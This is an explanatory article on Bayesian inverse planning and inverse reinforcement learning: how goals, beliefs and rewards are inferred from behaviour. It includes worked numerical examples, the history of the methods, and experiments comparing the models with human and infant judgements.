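# Inferring human goals from behaviour: Bayesian inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

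## The problem of inferring goals from actions

Bayesian inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning mainly to explain how people understand one another, while computer scientists developed IRL mainly to give machines tasks that nobody knows how to specify by hand. Both methods start with a model of how desires produce actions and use it to work backwards from a person's actions to their desires.

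People make the same inference every day, usually without noticing the assumption behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker may suppose that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is off to her next errand. Both explanations assume that she is running towards something she wants, by a route that will get her there. If people moved about with no regard to where they wanted to be, the direction she ran would be no evidence of what she wanted. The inference therefore needs a view about how people choose, as well as a record of what they did, and much of the disagreement in this field is about that view.

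### A model of how people choose

To calculate with such a view, researchers in both traditions use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It has five parts:

- states, written s, each of which is one way the situation can stand, such as the woman's being at a certain corner;
- actions, written a, which are the things the agent can do in a state;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
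- a reward function R(s, a), a rule that gives a number to each action in each state (or simply to each state) for how good it is for the agent;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

The word "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many activities fit the scheme. In golf, an example from Baker and colleagues, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities are spread more widely over outcomes for harder shots, and every stroke carries a penalty of 1.

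A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

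Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

Q-values make this a model of planning, because a tedious action can have a high Q-value if it leads to something worthwhile. In every state, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, assuming the agent will keep choosing this way. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why this computation is well defined. When γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies Bellman's equation, V(s) = max Q(s, a), where the maximum is over actions. A computer can find these values by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly.

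In this vocabulary, a goal is a state of the world that an agent is trying to bring about, and it is a special case of a reward function. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, each step carries a small penalty proportional to its length until the agent reaches the goal square, so the best plan is the shortest route. Reward functions can also express trade-offs, as when the woman wants to post her letter, but not if it means missing a train.

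The planner is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. A perfect optimiser has one planner, while a person who looks only one step ahead, or who forgets things when in a hurry, has a different one. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) states that inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related.

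The commonest assumption is Boltzmann rationality, also called the softmax rule. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes close to choosing perfectly. At values in between, the agent makes mistakes, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Researchers justify the rule in several ways, some of which attribute the randomness to the agent's thinking and others to what the observer doesn't know.

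### From actions to probabilities

With a planner in hand, an observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing the actions. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the actions if the person had that goal, which the planner determines. Inverse planning applies this rule to a model of planning.

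Suppose the woman stands at a corner with a station one block ahead of her and a post office one block behind. Each block of walking costs her 1, and over so short a trip there is no need to discount (γ = 1). If she wants the station, going on has a Q-value of −1. Turning back has a Q-value of −3, because she would walk one block the wrong way and then two blocks to the station. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives

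P(goes on | station) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88,

and so she turns back with probability 0.12. If she wants the post office, the two numbers change places. An onlooker who has seen her heading for the station might start with 80 per cent on the station and 20 per cent on the post office. She turns back. The probability of the post office is now

(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 0.65.

Another onlooker who sees the same turn but thinks she plans more reliably (β = 3) ends up assigning a probability of 99 per cent to the post office. A third, who also sees the turn but thinks she moves at random (β = 0), stays at 20 per cent.

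### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to predict an agent's behaviour from a complete Markov decision process (MDP), including its reward function. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the agent's behaviour and the rest of the MDP. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined IRL as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

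Once the softmax planner and its β are fixed, a reward function determines one policy, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a person might do. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best actions unchanged, and under the softmax rule, doubling the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same choice probabilities. Ng and Russell call this ambiguity degeneracy. Among the reward functions that fit, they preferred one that distinguishes the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. They offered this preference as a natural heuristic, and the observed behaviour provides no evidence for it.

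An observer who doesn't know what a person believes has even more possible goals to consider. Someone who walks to a post office that closed an hour ago may want stamps and not know the hours, or may know the hours and want to go to the café next door. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe called the problem highly underconstrained in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), because many combinations of belief and desire fit any sequence of behaviour. Bayes' rule ranks these explanations without eliminating them, and if two goals make the actions equally likely, their ranking depends entirely on the prior.

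### Where the idea came from

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. In 1963 Kalaba and Bellman asked which criterion functions would lead to a given optimal policy, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. A year later Rudolf Kalman studied the case of linear systems with quadratic costs. He was interested in control laws themselves, and wanted to know what the optimal ones have in common and how to tell whether a law is optimal in any sense.

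Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, turned Kalman's method on human beings. They wanted to know what people at the controls of a machine are trying to achieve. In their simplest case an operator holds near zero a quantity x that would fade at rate a if left alone, and does so by pushing back in proportion to it, with strength K. Suppose that the operator is minimising the total over time of qx² + u², where u is the push and q is the weight the operator puts on error relative to effort. Then

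q = K(K + 2a).

Here the inverse problem can be solved in one line, by calculating how much a person minds an error from how strongly they correct it. The solution is this simple because Obermayer and Muckler fixed the form of the cost function in advance. They had to because, as they remark, any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some cost function.

When Obermayer and Muckler applied the method to published models of human operators, some of the weights came out negative, as if the operators welcomed error. They suspected instead that their own assumptions were wrong, and that the operators might have been responding to quantities the fitted equations left out or minimising something other than squared error. This kind of mismatch between the planner a method assumes and the one the person has is now called misspecification.

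Economists came to the problem through Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which modelled how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust wanted a way to build an account of replacement investment from individual decisions. The wider aim of this approach, called structural econometrics, is to predict the effects of untried policies. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data alone cannot show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same drivers would do under different taxes.

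Machine learning researchers took up the problem because of a practical difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward is obvious for chess but not for clearing a table, and Rawat and Rust present IRL as a way to learn it from demonstrations. Russell posed the problem under its present name in 1998, and his 2000 paper with Ng gave the first algorithms. Russell and Ng wanted to let a machine acquire a skill from an expert, which they called apprenticeship learning, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Bagnell (2015), a roboticist, prefers the older name "inverse optimal control", arguing that reinforcement learning deals with an environment whose workings are unknown, whereas in the inverse problem the environment is usually known and only the reward is missing.

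Philosophers and psychologists started with the observer's point of view. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considers a person playing chess against a computer that is too complex to predict from its program or its circuits. The player's best hope of predicting the computer's move is to work out the most rational one, given the position and the aim of winning. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981) he set it out as a procedure, which is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He also meant this as a theory of belief, and argued that anything whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense.

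Dennett's procedure predicts actions from beliefs and goals. People reason backwards from the action when a prediction fails. They first revise the beliefs or goals they attributed to the person, supposing that the person had not heard, had not seen, or wanted something else. They question the person's rationality, and so their model of the planner, only after that. This order is often sound, but it would have led Obermayer and Muckler to the wrong conclusion that pilots like error.

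The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra studied how early in life such reasoning begins. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues reported that one-year-olds can identify an agent's goal from its movements and judge whether it pursues that goal rationally. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra argued that infants do this without attributing any beliefs. On their account, infants take a teleological stance, which relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation by assuming that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. An infant who knows any two of the three can infer the third.

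Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe brought the two lines of work together in 2005. They coined "inverse planning" by analogy with the description of vision as inverse graphics, used the softmax rule as the planner, and applied Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions. In a study of Zurcher or of pilots, the inferred rewards will be wrong unless the assumed planner matches the way those people really decide. Because Baker and colleagues were studying how onlookers reason, their planner only had to match what onlookers expect of other people, and it could do so even if the people observed planned badly.

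### What people want the inference for

An inferred goal lets an observer predict, imitate or help. The observer predicts by running the planner forwards again, which can work where a record of habits fails. Someone who knows that the woman wants to reach the post office can expect her to take the side street when roadworks close the main one, even if nobody has ever seen her take it. Imitation means adopting the goal, not just the movements. An apprentice who understands what a carpenter's cuts are for can make the same joint with a different saw. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely name on-line prediction and social learning as the two main functions of the human tendency to see actions as goal-directed.

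Helping is different because the goal has to remain the other person's. A helper who infers that the woman wants to post a letter should tell her that the post office has closed and that there is a postbox round the corner, not post letters of his own. To do this, he must separate what she wants from what she does not know. A wrong guess is also riskier when he is helping than when he is only watching, because he may send her the wrong way.

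## Working out which goal a person is pursuing

The woman who turned back at the corner had two possible destinations, and the onlooker saw her make one move. Bayesian inverse planning extends that calculation to more goals and longer walks. It has five steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each goal g a prior probability P(g).
2. For each goal, solve the planning problem of someone who has it. The solution gives a Q-value, Q_g(s, a), for every action in every state.
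3. Turn the Q-values into action probabilities, π_g(a|s), with the softmax rule.
4. Multiply each goal's prior by the probabilities of all the observed actions.
5. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1.

In one line, for actions a₁ to a_t in states s₁ to s_t,

P(g | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) × π_g(a₁|s₁) × … × π_g(a_t|s_t).

An observer can also update after every action, using each posterior as the prior for the next update, and will reach the same answer. If actions sometimes have unintended results and the observer sees only where the person ends up, the probability of each move is a sum over the actions that could have produced it.

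The list in step 1 raises its own problems, but once it exists, the planner computes the probability of each action under each goal from the layout of the situation. Baker and colleagues point out that earlier programs for recognising plans needed a programmer to supply these probabilities, or a large set of records from which to estimate them. With a planner, an observer can interpret behaviour in a place where nobody has watched anyone before.

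The planner also accounts for the rules of the situation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game show in which Alice is trying to reach one of three trophies behind coloured doors. In one version, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, the bronze is behind a red one, and a key opens only doors of its own colour. Alice picks up a red key, so she is probably after the bronze. In another version, the gold and silver are behind a green door, the bronze is again behind a red one, and a key opens only doors of a different colour. Alice picks up a red key again, but now she probably wants the gold or the silver. In NIPE, a language model translates the description into code, and an inverse planner then infers the goal.

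### A walker at a corner

Suppose a walker stands at a corner with walls to the south and west, so he can step only east or north. The café is four cells east, the library is four cells north, and the park is two cells east and two north. Each step gives a reward of −1 until he arrives. The three goals have equal priors, β is 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

Each Q-value below is the total reward if he takes the step and then follows a shortest route. If he wants the café, a step east leaves three more steps, so its Q-value is −4. A step north takes him to a cell five steps from the café, so its Q-value is −6. The softmax rule then gives a step east the probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88. If he wants the park, the two directions are equally good.

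| Goal | Q(east) | Q(north) | P(east) | × prior (1/3) | After one step east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.59 |
| Library | −6 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| Park | −4 | −4 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The walker is now one cell east of the corner. The wall still blocks him to the south, but he could go back west, so there are three actions to compare. He steps east again.

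| Goal | Q(east) | Q(north) | Q(west) | P(east) | × previous | After two steps east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | −3 | −5 | −5 | 0.787 | 0.462 | 0.74 |
| Library | −7 | −5 | −5 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Park | −3 | −3 | −5 | 0.468 | 0.156 | 0.25 |

The library is now very unlikely, but the probability of the park has dropped only from 0.33 to 0.25, because he is still on one of the six shortest routes from the corner to the park. The only evidence against the park is that he went east twice when going north would have been equally good for getting there. Even if we assumed he never made a mistake, the probability of the park would fall only to 0.2, since each step east would have probability 1 if he were going to the café and 1/2 if he were going to the park.

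His next move will be much more informative. He is now directly south of the park, so his best step is east if he is going to the café and north if he is going to the park. A third step east would lower the probability of the park to 0.04, and a step north would raise it to 0.70. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states like this one, where the policies for different goals differ most. In that work, a robot computes how much the policies differ in each state to find where a person's next action will be most informative.

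Evidence of this kind can build up quickly. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) applies the same rule to people steering a cursor towards one of several targets, giving higher probability to inputs that bring the cursor nearer the goal. On 194 test paths, the method picked the right target 74.6 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 per cent after half and 98.7 per cent after three quarters. The best value of β was 10, which cannot be compared directly with the walker's β because the value depends on the units used for costs.

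In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), Baker computes the Q-values differently, assuming that the person will keep choosing by the softmax rule. Each Q-value is therefore reduced to account for the mistakes the person can expect to make later. This changes the numbers but not the five steps.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Baker solved a separate Markov decision process for every candidate goal, which is practical in a small maze but not when the list of goals is very long. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) avoids the planner by having a language model write short programs that might describe the person's routine, then using Bayes' rule to weigh them against what the person did. Each program assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides the small remainder ε among the other actions. However, if a routine leaves out its purpose, an observer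 can't tell from it what the person would do if someone locked the usual door.

### Predicting the next step

To predict an action, the observer averages over the goals that are still possible:

P(next action a | past actions) = Σ π_g(a|s) × P(g | past actions), summing over goals g.

For the walker after two steps, the probability of a third step east is

0.74 × 0.79 + 0.01 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.11 ≈ 0.61.

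The same sum gives probabilities of 0.28 for a step north and 0.11 for a step west. An observer who considered only the most likely goal, the café, would give a step east a probability of 0.79, and would be more surprised if the walker turned into the park than an observer who considered every goal.

When the surroundings change, such as when there are roadworks on the woman's way to the post office, the observer works out a new plan for each goal and averages the resulting predictions, using the same weights as before.

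### Routes not taken

In step 3, the probability of an action depends on the alternatives, because the softmax rule divides by a sum over all available actions. The same movements can therefore support different conclusions about the person's goal in different surroundings.

In one maze used by Baker and colleagues, a wall rises from the bottom edge between the agent and two goals, A at the upper right and B at the lower right. When the wall is solid, the shortest way to either goal is over the top, so taking that route doesn't indicate which goal the agent wants. When the wall has a gap in the middle, going through the gap is a better way to reach B, so going over the top is evidence against B. People who watched animations of the agent doing this also gave B a lower probability.

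Suppose going over the top has a utility of −10 for either goal, while going through the gap has a utility of −8 for B and −12 for A. Treat the route as a single choice with β = 1. Someone who wants B goes over the top with probability 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, and someone who wants A does so with probability 0.88. With equal priors, seeing the person go over the top raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88. If the wall had no gap, the probability would stay at 0.5.

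An observer therefore has to know what else the person could have done. The inference also assumes that the person knew about the gap, but someone new to the building might not.

### Goals that change

In one version of the maze with the gap, the agent goes over the top and then turns down towards B. If it wanted B all along, its whole route was a mistake, but it might instead have headed for A at first and then changed its mind.

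To allow for this, let c be the chance that a person picks a new goal before any given step. The observer first loosens the previous conclusion,

P(g now) = (1 − c) × P(g at the last step) + c × P(g),

where the last term is the original prior, and then multiplies by the probability of the new action as before. Under this rule the new pick can happen to be the old goal again. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, used a variant in which the new goal always differs from the old one.

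Suppose the walker takes his two steps east and then two steps west, back to the corner. If his goal cannot change, the café is still the most probable goal at 0.71, followed by the library at 0.15 and the park at 0.14. The steps west would be mistakes if he wanted the café, and the steps east would be mistakes if he wanted the library. The café is more probable because someone who wanted the library could equally well have gone north at each of the two steps back. If his goal can change, with c = 0.1, the library becomes the most probable at 0.53, followed by the café at 0.38 and the park at 0.09. The steps east now count for less because he may have had a different goal when he took them.

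When c = 0, the goal is fixed and old steps count as much as recent ones. When c = 1, only the latest step counts, and the method reduces to the rule of thumb that people want whatever they just moved towards.

An observer can also use the walker's later steps to infer what he wanted at an earlier moment. This takes two passes through the record. The forward pass computes the probability of each goal from the steps up to that moment, and the backward pass computes how probable the later steps are if he had that goal then. Multiplying the two and normalising gives the probability of each goal at that moment, given the whole record. With c = 0 this probability is the same at every moment, because the walker has only one goal throughout.

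A model that lets a person's goal change can explain past behaviour more easily than it can predict future behaviour. Suppose a man spends half of each walk heading for the market and the other half heading home. The model can learn these proportions but not which goal comes first, as Baker notes of a similar case. Someone who knows that the man shops on his way home can predict that he will head for the market first.

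### Subgoals and the cost of complexity

A person with a complex goal has a list of places to visit in order, ending with the destination. The planner divides the path into legs and plans each leg towards the next place on the list.

The prior in Baker's thesis builds these lists at random. With probability κ the person adds a stop, chosen evenly from the N cells of the map, and keeps adding stops with the same probability each time. With probability 1 − κ the person stops adding and picks a destination, again evenly from the N cells. A particular list with n stops before the destination therefore has the prior probability

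(1 − κ)κⁿ / Nⁿ⁺¹.

Each extra stop multiplies the prior by κ/N, where κ reflects how often people make stops and 1/N reflects how many other places the stop could have been.

The prior needs to penalise complex goals because a sufficiently complex goal can fit any behaviour. An observer could explain a drunk man's walk perfectly by supposing that he meant to visit every paving stone he stepped on, in that order. This goal would fit the walk better than "he is going home", but it would not help predict what he will do tomorrow. Bayes' rule balances the better fit against the lower prior, which statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor.

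On a map of 20 cells with κ = 1/2, each stop in an explanation divides its prior probability by 40. On the walker's street, where one direction is best and a wrong step wastes 2, a right step is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as a wrong one. A single stray step is too little evidence for a stop, because 7.4 is less than 40. Two stray steps in a row, if a stop would turn both into right ones, favour the stop by a factor of about 55, which is enough to make it the better explanation.

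Two steps off the direct route on different days are equally strong evidence of a planned stop if they lead to the same place. Assuming the stop lowers the explanation's prior probability only once, but it helps explain every walk. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly goes a few blocks out of the way at the same spot and time of day, perhaps for groceries. The evidence is stronger if the person also passes that spot on the way home from the doctor's, because a quirk of the usual route couldn't explain that. They connect this with the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that reaching the same end by different means is a sign of intention.

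An observer may not know in advance whether to expect fixed goals, changing goals or stops along the way. Baker treats the kind of goal as another unknown, gives each kind a prior, and uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each explains all the paths seen so far, averaging over the particular goals of that kind.

### When the person cannot see everything

So far the walker has known where everything is. Someone who walks to a closed post office may not know that it is closed, but what they are carrying can help an observer judge whether they do. *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a conference paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), considers a student called Harold who finds the campus library locked. If he arrives after hours with a book due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box.

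To handle such cases the observer needs a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent does not know the full state and must act on what it believes. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built their model of the observer around one. They divide the state into the agent's own position x, which the agent knows, and the rest of the world y, which it may not. A belief b is a probability for each possible y. The model has three parts:

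- Perception: from position x the agent receives an observation o, with probability P(o|x, y). In their model the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight.
- Belief: the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule, b_new(y) ∝ P(o|x, y) × b_old(y).
- Planning: the agent chooses by the softmax rule, but the Q-value of an action now depends on the belief. It is an average over the worlds the agent thinks possible, and it takes account of what the agent might learn on the way.

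The observer then inverts all three parts together. For a single action a, with b₀ the belief before looking, b₁ the belief after looking, R the reward function and s the whole situation (x and y),

P(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s).

From right to left, the factors represent the prior, what the agent would see, what it would conclude, and what it would then do. The observer uses Bayes' rule to reason about an agent who also uses Bayes' rule. For a whole path, the observer repeats the calculation at every step. The agent's reward function stays fixed, while its belief changes with what it sees.

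Their main example is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks sometimes come, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. As he leaves his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

His path makes sense once the model includes his beliefs. If he had known where every truck was, he could have stopped at the Korean truck the first time. He walked past it, so he wanted something else and thought it might be round the corner. He then turned away from the Lebanese truck, so he didn't want that either. His favourite was therefore the Mexican truck, which he must have expected to find but which was not on campus that day. An observer who considered only the trucks that were there could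 not have identified it.

A simplified version shows how belief and desire combine. Let lunch be worth 10 to him at the Korean truck and 20 at the Mexican one. Going round the building costs 4 extra steps if he finds the Mexican truck there and 8 if he has to come back. If he gives it probability p, then going to look is worth

p × (20 − 4) + (1 − p) × (10 − 8) = 2 + 14p,

compared with 10 for eating at once. At p = 0.9 and β = 1 he goes to look with probability 0.99, and at p = 0.1 with probability 0.001. His detour is therefore strong evidence that he expected the truck. But if the Mexican lunch were worth 40 to him, looking would be the better choice whenever p was above 0.24, where before it had to be above 0.57. A keen appetite with a faint hope can produce the same walk as a mild preference with a firm belief. The observer can only spread probability over such combinations, which is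 why the method has to infer beliefs and desires jointly.

A change of goal could also explain why the student turned back, but not why he turned where he did. He could have changed his mind anywhere along the way, but he turned just as the far spot came into view, which is where someone who had hoped to find the Mexican truck there would turn.

Beliefs cannot explain every path. Of the 78 paths that Baker and colleagues generated for their experiment, five had no rational interpretation under the model. In these, the student took the longer way round to look at the far spot, when a shorter way would have shown him the same thing and was better whatever he believed or wanted.

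The same model lets an observer learn about the world from what someone else does. In a second set of scenes, Baker and colleagues hid the food carts from the observer. There are three carts, A, B and C, one each to the north, west and east, and the student prefers A to B and B to C. A and B may be closed, while C is always open. From where he starts, he can see only the north spot. He walks far enough to see the west spot, then comes back and eats at the north one without looking east. If C were in the north, he would not have settled for it before checking the east spot. If A were there and open, he would not have left. So the north cart is B. If he had then found C in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. He must have found A in the west and found it closed, so C is in the east.

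The student in the model looks round corners because doing so can lead to a better lunch, not because of a separate rule for gathering information. If the building had a window nearer than the corner, he would sometimes look through that first. Including information gathering makes planning much harder, since the planner has to consider every belief the student might come to hold as well as every place he might stand. Most problems of this kind are too hard to solve exactly, and Baker and colleagues used approximate solutions even for their small campus. Some newer systems use language models for part of the work. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes one line of work in which a language model estimates the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule.

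## Tests of whether people infer goals this way

Psychologists test whether people use something like inverse planning by looking at the conclusions they reach, since people don't consciously calculate Q-values when they watch someone act. They show the same behaviour to people and to a model, and compare the probabilities each gives to the possible goals. If people reason as the model does, the two sets of probabilities should correlate, and simpler rules that involve no planning should predict people's judgements less well.

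### Judging goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind for their 2009 paper, using the mazes described earlier. They told participants that each moving dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots cross a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, which contained three marked goals and a wall. The animation paused partway through, and participants chose the likeliest goal and rated the other two against it. The researchers made 99 stimuli by varying the wall, the position of one goal, the path and the moment of the pause.

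The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. Three were inverse planners, which assumed a fixed goal, a goal that could change, or a goal with a possible stop on the way. The fourth was a heuristic, the rule of thumb that an agent wants whatever it has just moved towards. They measured fit by correlation, which is 1 when predictions and ratings lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit any one set of ratings better, so they used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each model to some of the stimuli and computing its correlation on the others.

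| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1 the changing-goals model scored highest, but only 0.01 above the heuristic, though the gap was statistically significant. The two are very different accounts of the mind, but they scored similarly because most trials don't distinguish them. When an agent is following the shortest path to one goal, its last step points to the same goal as its whole path.

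Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If people assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to a goal on three trials and a model assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 1, even though the model is far less certain than the people.

Trials are informative when the last step and the earlier steps favour different goals. In some mazes, the wall has a gap but the agent goes over the top of the wall instead. By its tenth step, it is moving in a direction that suits goals A and B equally, so the heuristic gives them nearly equal probabilities. People rated A almost twice as likely as B because the agent had not used the gap. All three inverse planners also favoured A.

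On some of these trials the agent then turned towards B. People, the heuristic and the changing-goals model all switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, and the model with a stop shifted only weakly. Only the changing-goals model matched people both before and after the turn. All of the heuristic's outliers came from trials at these two moments in the gap mazes, and these trials are much better evidence for inverse planning than the difference between 0.97 and 0.96.

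Experiment 2 used 95 stimuli and another 16 people, who watched each path to its end and then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. The fixed-goal model and the model with a stop assume a single goal for the whole path, so they give the same answer wherever the mark is. People's answers changed along the path, so both models fitted badly. The heuristic still did well, at 0.91 against 0.95 for the changing-goals model, so this experiment is stronger evidence that people allow for changes of mind than that they infer goals by inverse planning.

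Experiment 3 tested how people predict an agent's next path. The 23 participants saw an agent reach its goal by a path that bent at some point, then rated two possible paths from a new starting place, one direct and one passing through the same bend. They saw up to four example paths before the last rating. When a wall explained the bend, people expected the direct path. When nothing explained it, they expected the agent to go through that point again, and they were more confident when the detour was longer or when more examples had passed through the same place. The model with a stop reproduced this pattern. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goals model and the heuristic, both of which the researchers had to extend before they could make any predictions here, treated the bend as an arbitrary deviation and predicted more of them.

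These comparisons all use averages over participants. If half the participants were sure the goal was A and half were sure it was B, the average would be 0.5 for each, and a model that gave each goal a probability of 0.5 would fit perfectly without describing any participant. A model can therefore fit the averages well even if individuals reach their answers in quite different ways.

### Judging beliefs as well as desires

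The maze experiments tested inferences about agents who could see everything. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues tested whether people also infer what an agent believes. Sixteen participants watched the student's walks and rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far parking spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios.

The researchers compared their full model with two versions that each lacked one part. In the "true belief" version, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in the "no cost" version, walking carries no penalty. A fourth model, the motion heuristic, did not represent mental states and predicted ratings directly from movement towards or away from each truck.

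| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-belief model fails on beliefs because it cannot represent a student who hopes for a truck that isn't there. The no-cost model's failure is less obvious, but the lunch example from the previous section explains it. With the Korean lunch worth 10 and the Mexican lunch worth 20, a student who gives the Mexican truck probability p and pays nothing to walk values going to look at

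p × 20 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 + 10p,

which is never less than the 10 he gets by eating at once. With β = 1, he goes to look with probability 0.73 at p = 0.1 and almost 1 at p = 0.9, so his detour hardly distinguishes a doubtful student from a hopeful one. With the walking costs of the earlier example, the hopeful student was about 700 times as likely to make the detour. An observer who ignores effort therefore loses most of the evidence about belief.

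The motion heuristic predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone give no strong reason to prefer the full model. However, the heuristic's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside either, so it missed finer differences that barely affect the correlation. It also did worst on desires.

The figure of 0.91 for desires also needs qualifying. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to people's desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07) and only a weak one to their belief ratings (0.28). Most of the fit therefore comes from differences between the types. The model did correctly predict that a scene's layout would affect people's judgements of belief more than their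 judgements of desire.

The hidden-carts column comes from the scenes described earlier, in which observers had to locate three carts from the student's path. Each of 176 people recruited online rated six arrangements for each of 19 paths. The motion heuristic needed 48 fitted weights for this task, compared with 10 for the trucks, and still reached only 0.61. The full model also matched people's uncertainty. People were less certain when the student looked in all three places before returning to one of them than after a shorter search, because several combinations of open and closed carts could explain the longer route. However, participants had learned the rules of the search from the instructions, so some may have solved the paths as logic puzzles rather than using whatever process they normally use to interpret strangers' behaviour.

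### Infants and efficient action

Infants can't rate probabilities, but they look longer at events they don't expect. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely and colleagues showed infants a small circle that repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle. Then they removed the rectangle. In the test events, the small circle either made its usual jump or took a straight path, which the infants hadn't seen before. The infants looked longer at the jump, which was familiar but had become an inefficient way to reach the large circle.

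Other theorists had suggested that infants respond to signs of life in the movement, a rival view mentioned by Csibra (2003) in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. The small circle in the original study did move by itself, but Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report similar results after removing every cue that the circle was alive or an agent. They also report that nine-month-old infants respond in the same way.

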